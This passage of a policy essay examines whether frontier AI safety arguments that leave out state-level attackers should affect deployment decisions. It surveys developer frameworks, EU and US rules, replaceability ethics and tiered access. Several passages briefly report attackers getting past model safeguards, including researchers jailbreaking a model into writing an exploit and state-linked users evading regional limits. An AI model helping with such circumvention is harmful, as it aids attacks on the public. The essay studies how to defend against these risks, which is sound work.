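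It also matters whether an attack was foreseeable. The Third Circuit cited a legal principle that a crime does not excuse someone who should have realized they were creating an opportunity for it. Developers have published cases of state groups using their models, so they would have trouble arguing that such misuse was unforeseeable. The Ninth Circuit raised a related objection, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called terrorism too remote to study while spending heavily on preventing it. These were environmental cases about a public agency, so they don't show that a court would hold a developer liable.

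The harm from a model can also fall outside the country whose government oversees its developer. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission justified excluding enemy attacks partly by saying that the risk "is shared by the nation as a whole". Americans near a reactor could vote for the government that licensed and defended it. When Russian spies used Claude against Ukrainian defense companies, the victims couldn't vote in the United States, where Anthropic is based, or rely on its armed forces to protect them. Fallout from a reactor can also cross borders, but harm abroad is much more common with a model.

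Insurance is a closer comparison in this respect, because NotPetya was also a tool that caused damage across many countries. But insurance customers receive the exclusion in writing and can buy other coverage, set money aside for losses, or improve their defenses. The victims of a misused model usually have no contract with the developer and may never have seen its safety argument.

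## What do company frameworks and laws require for risks outside the argument?

No rule in force clearly requires a developer to estimate the risk from every excluded attacker before releasing a model. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest, because developers who sign it must judge whether a model's overall risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy also calls for an assessment of overall risk but sets no limit on how high that risk can be. State laws in the US mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

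### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". That wording covered total risk, even though the policy's security standard excluded most state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the commitment. The company argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

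The current version, 3.4, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat model, Anthropic must analyze the "remaining absolute risk", or residual risk. It must then assess overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. A new public model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones needs its own published analysis.

This is a test of total residual risk, but only for the threat models that Anthropic chooses to include. Anthropic has to explain how it chose them, so readers have a chance to notice a gap. The policy's minimum list still does not cover a state program that makes a known weapon. Anthropic's August 2026 report handles a similar problem well in its section on misaligned models, where "Threat modeling is sufficient" is one of the claims it supports. A misuse argument that included this claim would need to justify its exclusions.

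The policy also sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the decision. They can delay a model even when no rule requires it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic put off its latest model by six weeks in November 2026 to develop new protections, and that it may extend the delay in January.

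Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the 2026 rewrite at first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they worry that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will cause much less outcry than a broken promise to pause. They came to see the change more favorably after studying it closely, in particular because the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. They had also doubted from the start that Anthropic would ever pause. Under the old policy, it could have avoided pausing by arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

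### Clauses about other developers' models

Several companies may consider rival models when they assess risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) permits a release when safeguards have brought residual risk to "an acceptable level". In judging this, Google considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it treats the marginal risk of its own release as "likely low". Google also considers how often related harm has happened before, which is a poor guide to rare attacks by states.

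Google also treats any model below its capability thresholds as acceptable. In 2025 its threshold for weapons of mass destruction covered attackers with low to medium resources. A model could stay below such a threshold and still help a state.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

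Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed such a step only in an "extreme emergency". According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under the current policy, Anthropic must get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk.

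These clauses can hide the exclusion of state actors. Suppose a new model would add 10 units of expected harm a year through novices and 40 through states if no similar model existed. A rival has already released one that is almost as good, so the new model adds only 2 units. The developer reports the 2 units, which may well be correct. But it never had to find out how much of the 50 units came from states, so readers don't learn that states account for most of the harm the two models make possible.

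Excluding state actors could also make the figure of 2 units wrong. If both models help novices equally well, tests with novices will show no difference. But a state might still find the new model far better at a difficult task, such as the browser attacks that American models managed in July 2026 and Kimi K3 did not. The developer would then have assumed that the rival model would serve every attacker equally well after checking only the weakest ones.

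### Meta's test of catastrophic outcomes

Meta avoids part of this problem by comparing its models with a world that has no general-purpose AI, so a rival's release can't make Meta's models look safer. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, published in April 2026, lists catastrophic outcomes. If a model could "substantially contribute" to one of them, Meta may release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The 2025 version applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" such an outcome, a much harder condition to meet. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also has a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

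Meta's list includes only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that couldn't happen at that scale, at that cost or through that attacker with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. The list may therefore exclude a government that can already make a known weapon, even if AI would let it make the weapon faster. Meta does include one scenario in which a group with extensive resources speeds up work on a new biological agent.

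Meta's check before release partly measures whether safeguards work on a standard test. As an example, Meta requires at least 80 percent refusals or safe answers on a set of biology questions, and at least 40 percent when testers use typical methods of attack. Suppose a model blocked exactly 40 percent of attacks, and each attempt was independent. The chance that it blocked five in a row would be

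0.4^5 ≈ 1 percent

A model's score against typical attacks can't show how well it would resist a state team that invents its own attacks. This is true even though a single unsafe answer doesn't amount to a weapon and Meta may set a stricter standard for riskier models.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the French nonprofit SaferAI compared the published frameworks of 12 companies. It scored each one from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

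Some of the weakest results concern total risk. No company defined the risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. None scored above 50 percent for showing that its safeguards would keep residual risk within its own limits. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on tracking outside changes in risk, such as attackers becoming more capable. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, scored above 10 percent for explaining why they left out whole areas of risk.

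The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with good practices and a vague document scores poorly. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. It scored the 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks, which both companies have since replaced.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter dates from July 2025. A signatory must examine four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and look for others. It sets its own acceptance criteria, applies them with a safety margin to each risk and to "the overall systemic risk", and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

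This test covers total residual risk, and its wording doesn't exclude states. The Code's description of weapons risk includes both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the harm they can achieve. Increased harm would cover a state program that is already capable.

The Code names kinds of attackers mainly in its security rules. A developer must state whom it intends to keep out, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The developer largely decides whether to expect a foreign intelligence service. It also largely decides how much risk is acceptable, since the Code gives no number.

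A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes what would make the justification fail. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act's duties apply to it anyway.

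### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction, regardless of who receives it.

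The definition is narrower for cyberattacks, which count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025, people chose the targets and approved each break-in, so a similar operation might fall outside the law even if it did enormous damage. The law also excludes lawful activity by the US federal government.

SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A developer whose framework covers only novices could comply by following it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, but SaferAI's researchers point out that what would count as one is unclear. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that counted only novices and then announced that its model's total risk was low might break that rule.

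Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so a departure from its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate SB 53.

New York came closer to regulating total risk. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

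### Official guidance

The UK government's AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in 2025. They recommend that a developer begin by stating which attackers its safeguards should withstand and what it assumes about them, which lets a reader see which attackers are excluded. The principles don't call for an estimate of the risk from those excluded attackers, because they deal with whether safeguards are good enough for their stated purpose.

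The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader view in its draft guidance on managing misuse risk, last revised in January 2025. It advises developers to identify who might misuse a model, estimate the risk, and make sure they have managed it before release. Both sets of guidance are voluntary.

### The US federal position in December 2026

Federal rules for frontier models are still mostly voluntary. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, could require auditors to check which attackers a safety argument leaves out.

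Congress has three major proposals before it, none of them law. Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would allow the government to block a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards.
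- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would keep any advanced model off the market until the government approved it.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A regulator that can block a release could demand an estimate of the risk from states and draw on intelligence that companies don't have. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability might not cover misuse by a state, since the model would be doing what its user intended.

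The Commerce Department already restricted a model without any of these bills when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Who would notice an omission

A developer that left out an attacker would usually be the first to know, and outsiders would have few ways to find out.

| Rule | Who sees the risk assessment | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees in full; the public with redactions | The board and trust can withhold approval if a comparison with rivals plays a major role |
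| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| SB 53 | The public, in summary; a state emergency office for models used inside the company | No, but the attorney general can seek fines |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The public, in summary; a new state office | No, but the state can seek fines |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | The accord is voluntary |
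| Bills before Congress | A federal regulator | Yes, if they pass |

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version is heavily redacted. A yearly outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, finds that Google also relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

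The AI Office is best placed to notice an omission because it receives the developer's reasoning and can demand more. But it would have to look for an attacker the report doesn't mention, and it may lack the intelligence information to judge how much that attacker would gain. In the United States, an employee who had read the full assessment would be the most likely person to reveal an omission. SB 53 protects employees who report certain catastrophic dangers, but they would first have to recognize that the assessment had left out an attacker.

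## Should risk from excluded attackers change or block a deployment decision?

Risk from excluded attackers should change a deployment decision when the model would help those attackers a lot, and it should block the dangerous capability when no available measure would reduce that help enough. Leaving an attacker out of a safety argument is not by itself a reason to block a model. People who agree on this can still disagree about who has to weigh the risk and what might outweigh it.

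### Leaving the rest to the decision-maker

A developer can defend an argument that excludes state actors as a sensible division of labor. An engineer who certifies a building's fire exits doesn't estimate the chance of arson, and that doesn't make the certificate misleading. The building's owner or the city considers both. American law already lets owners of nuclear reactors leave defense against enemy states to the government. Developers can also test their safeguards against novices fairly well but have little evidence about state programs. If they had to combine the two in one claim, a guess about states could outweigh the test results, and readers would lose the part they could rely on.

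This defense works only if somebody weighs the rest, and the company that writes the argument often makes the decision too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says that Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong. He also objects that the policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. But he sees a danger in the alternative of giving a government an arbitrary veto over releases, since the government could use it to pressure companies about other things.

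The US government weighs some of this risk. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The NSA probably knows far more than any developer about what foreign states can already do. But its reviews are secret, so readers of a published safety argument can't tell whether anyone considered the risk from state actors for that model. A developer can most easily defend a narrow argument when it can name an agency that has agreed to weigh the excluded risk.

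### If states will get the capability anyway

If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, withholding yours would deprive your users of its benefits without protecting anyone. Philosophers call this the problem of replaceability, which is whether an act matters less if someone else would have done it anyway.

In a 1973 example from Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. Judged only by its consequences, accepting looks right, because George would do the work more slowly. A cautious developer can make a similar case for releasing its own well-guarded model before a careless rival dominates the market. Williams objected that judging George's choice this way ignores his convictions and his particular responsibility for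 his own actions.

In 1975, Jonathan Glover offered a different reply, for people who care only about outcomes. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers go hungry again. Derek Parfit later argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference alone. Similarly, ten developers could each truthfully report that their own release added almost nothing to the risk, even if the ten releases together added a lot.

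Delay also has calculable value. Suppose a capability causes 40 units of expected harm a year once states have it. Suppose also that four developers reach it at six-month intervals, and the last one publishes its model's weights.

- If only the first developer withholds its model, states wait six months for the second one's. This avoids 20 units of harm.
- If the first three all withhold, states wait 18 months, which avoids 60 units.
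- If the first developer releases and the second withholds, the second avoids nothing.

A developer that expects the others to release will therefore see little point in holding back. If they all expect this, they all release, and the prediction comes true because they believed it. Each might have been willing to wait if it had trusted the others to wait too.

Company policies contain this reasoning. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, ailabwatch quotes Google DeepMind as saying that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Even though it criticizes the companies, ailabwatch thinks a safety-focused developer shouldn't adopt the highest level of security alone, partly because of pressure from less careful rivals. A binding rule or a credible agreement could remove that pressure.

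The replaceability argument is much stronger when tests show that a substitute already exists than when it relies on a forecast of what rivals will release next year. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Keeping Fable 5 from a foreign state would therefore not have denied that state this particular ability.

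### Counting every victim

A death in an epidemic is just as bad whether the virus came from a government laboratory or a sect. If a developer would refuse to release a model that added 40 units of harm by helping novices, it needs a good reason to accept the same 40 units from helping states, and having tested only novices isn't a good reason. On this view, only the total harm matters, and a developer that leaves out part of it hasn't yet shown that its model is safe enough to release.

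The best reply is that this standard could rule out every useful model. States use ordinary tools for military work, so a model that writes better software or translates more accurately will help some weapons program. A very small improvement to a large program could exceed a fixed limit on added harm, even if the developer hardly affected what the program could do. The developer also can't promise that no state will ever defeat its safeguards. Anthropic raised a related objection to the June restriction in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

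Counting only added harm solves part of this problem, since a developer is not responsible for everything states already do. The rest depends on whether the limit is absolute. If it is, a model that prevents thousands of deaths from disease could still fail because it adds a modest amount of harm. Someone who argues from the victims' point of view should also care about the people the model would save, who don't care which class of user saved them. That is a reason to weigh total harm against total benefit, which requires the developer to count both.

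### When help for defenders outweighs help for states

In cyber operations, the benefits can be large and closely tied to the risk. A software maker that finds and fixes a flaw protects its customers from both criminals and states. Defenders also have advantages that intruders lack, such as access to their own source code and the right to test their systems openly. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, said in an open letter that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's call to use this "defenders' window".

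The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), made a similar point about code-breaking in July. The internet is replacing older encryption with post-quantum methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding weaknesses, because researchers can test the new methods before everyone depends on them.

But defenders may benefit too late. The same open letter warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Suppose a software maker fixes a flaw promptly, but a hospital takes 30 days to install the fix. The hospital is exposed for 16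 days if attackers need two weeks to build an exploit, and for almost all 30 if they need 31 minutes.

The people who benefit may also not be the people at risk. A large software company can use early access to secure its own products, while a small water utility with old equipment mainly faces better-equipped attackers. In biology, developing a cancer drug faster doesn't help someone who dies in a deliberate epidemic. A developer can still decide that the total benefit outweighs the risk, but it should identify who bears that risk and try to protect those people first.

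### Between release and refusal

Developers have many options short of refusing to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists user verification, tiered access and staged deployment among the common ways to control access.

Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is the clearest example of tiered access. In April 2026, only selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software got access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first model of this class. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group. Anthropic said the two are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Partners with Mythos 5 could use its full cyber abilities.

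Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, it widened its restrictions to most of biology and chemistry, partly out of concern about "well-resourced malicious actors", so the split between versions addresses attackers whom its 2025 deployment argument left out. To get the strongest version, a state would have to defeat the classifiers, pass as a trusted customer or steal the weights. The split doesn't protect against theft, because anyone who steals the model has both versions.

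Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. By August, it had cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent, but Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The next version, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, let the public find software flaws but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic kept the split in November's version 5.2. Organizations can apply for Mythos through one program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

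This caution burdens researchers. In August, Anthropic expanded its support for scientists but still limited those in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models. The company had considered holding back Fable 5 until it had more precise safeguards, which would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. Instead, it blocked one field so it could release the model for other uses sooner.

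Identity checks make vetted access possible. OpenAI requires applicants for its biology program to prove their identity and affiliation, and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. These requirements would stop many impostors, but they would be less effective against a state's own infectious disease institute, which could answer every question truthfully and still share its results with a weapons program. Bruce Ivins, the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably also have met the requirements.

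**Regional limits** are cruder. State-linked users have repeatedly got around Anthropic's, and the sudden restriction in June left every user without access for almost three weeks.

**Early access for defenders** addresses the problem of timing. In June, Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements first, because every new partner is another place where a state could gain access. In September, OpenAI planned something similar for its Astra model, which had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI would initially limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers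 ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Delaying deployment can prevent attacks if somebody uses the time to protect against them, for example by fixing software flaws. Otherwise, it only postpones them.

Working with governments gives a developer information it can't get elsewhere, such as which states have active weapons programs. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Governments have also asked for restrictions directly, as when Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). But a government may want a powerful model for its own spies or use its influence to favor its own companies.

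### A decision table

Two questions determine which of these options makes sense: how much the model adds for excluded attackers, and whether any available measure can reduce it. Let A be the harm the model would add through excluded attackers, and R the residual risk from covered ones. A measure removes a fraction q of A but costs c in lost benefits. If the model's benefits are B, measured in the same units as the harm, the net benefit of releasing it with the measure is

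(B − c) − (1 − q) × A − R

Suppose B is 30, R is 1 and A is 40. Releasing the model without the measure gives 30 − 40 − 1 = −11, so the developer should not do it. Vetted access that removes three-quarters of A and lowers B by 10 gives 20 − 10 − 1 = 9, so a restricted release is worthwhile. If the best measure removes only a tenth of A and lowers B by 1, the result is 29 − 36 − 1 = −8, and the developer should withhold the model. If A is only 1, releasing the model without the measure gives 28, and a measure that lowers B by 10 would do more harm than good.

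| Added for excluded attackers | A measure would reduce it substantially | No available measure would |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Release, and use the measure only if it is cheap | Release, publish the estimate and check it again for the next model |
| A lot | Release with the measure, after testing it against a strong team | Withhold the dangerous capability until defenses improve or withholding no longer helps |
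| Unknown | Start with the measure and relax it as evidence comes in | Keep access to a small group while experts test the model |

A developer can withhold a capability without withholding the whole model, as with the Fable classifiers. The developer should also measure A against what attackers could do if it withheld the capability, so a free equivalent that already exists reduces A. If the developer only expects an equivalent, A falls only from the date that equivalent is likely to appear.

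The formula doesn't settle the ethical dispute. Someone who thinks benefits can't justify exposing other people to catastrophe would add a cap on total added harm. With a cap of 5, even the restricted release in the example would fail, because it adds 11. No one can measure these quantities precisely, so a developer should try several plausible values of A. If the answer changes from one value to another, the "unknown" row applies.

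### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei reports that the companies think they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but have not done so.

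A state would probably gain much more from these findings than a novice would. It can afford the computing power, and it may have years of intercepted messages that it could not read when it collected them. An argument that covered only novices would miss most of the danger, so the findings belong in the "a lot" row.

Developers can take measures to reduce this risk. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher.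 Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them gave states little to exploit.

The joint statement endorses the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may be true, and it is a good reason to replace vulnerable systems quickly. But the companies still kept their methods secret, so they evidently think it is worth making adversaries find the weaknesses themselves. The table also supports releasing models with this capability blocked and keeping the methods secret while defenders replace their systems, though this can't protect messages that a state has already recorded.

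The government should decide when to disclose the methods, because the whole internet is exposed and no company knows what foreign agencies can already break. The NSA should not decide alone, because it reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones and could benefit from a weakness that stays secret. Agencies responsible for commerce and civilian security should share the decision, and allied governments should have a say because their citizens use the same cryptography. The current arrangement is unclear. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether they all did.

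### Advanced biology in Mythos

It is less certain how much the Mythos models' biology abilities add for a state program, because nobody has tested them with a team like a state's. This case therefore falls in the "unknown" row. Since a measure is available, Anthropic should start with restricted access and relax it as evidence comes in, which is roughly what it has done.

Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official, wants to reserve models with this level of biological capability for trusted researchers. He told Volz it was "imperative" to deny them to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. His proposal fits the table, but it would also exclude civilian scientists in those countries. If "trusted" came to mean "American", it would exclude many others, including scientists in countries where chikungunya spreads, who have at least as much reason to study it as scientists in Boston. Mythos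 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organizations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners.

The developer can decide how to tune its classifiers, since it sees how often they block harmless work. A public body should decide which institutions qualify for unrestricted access. It would need health experts as well as intelligence officials, and rejected scientists should be able to appeal. The life sciences program that Anthropic developed with the US government could be a starting point.

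Delay is also less useful here than in cryptography. Once organizations adopt post-quantum methods, the old weaknesses matter much less, but a software update can't make people immune to a new virus. Vetted access might have to continue until a free model is equally capable, and then it would no longer keep any capability from states. Delay is worthwhile mainly if governments use the time to work on vaccines, disease surveillance and screening of DNA orders.

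### What all four positions could accept

People who hold these four positions will sometimes reach different decisions about the same model, but they could agree on what a developer should disclose before release.

1. **The excluded attackers and the reason for each exclusion.** The developer should specify whether it thinks the attacker gains nothing, can't be stopped, or is someone else's responsibility.
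2. **An estimate of the risk they add.** This should be a range, given both as an amount and as a share of the total. "We don't know" is acceptable if the developer then treats the risk as unknown when it decides.
3. **The owner of that risk.** The developer should name the agency or person responsible and confirm that they have seen the estimate and accepted the job.
4. **What would reopen the decision.** A much stronger model, a new jailbreak or evidence of state use could each be a reason.

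A developer might write, "We exclude state programs because our safeguards would probably not stop them. We think these programs account for 20 to 70 percent of the risk this model adds, or 1 to 9 units. The Commerce Department received our estimate in March and agreed to review it." If some details would help an attacker, the developer could share them only with the government.

Estimating the risk from excluded attackers doesn't weaken a narrow safety argument, since the tested claim stays separate from the estimate. Someone who thinks states will get the capability anyway can argue for a low figure, and someone who stresses the benefits to defenders can list those benefits alongside it. Someone who counts every victim will want more than an estimate, but it does show the decision-maker the harm that the narrow argument leaves out. If no agency agrees to take responsibility for that risk,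 the developer has to weigh it before releasing the model.
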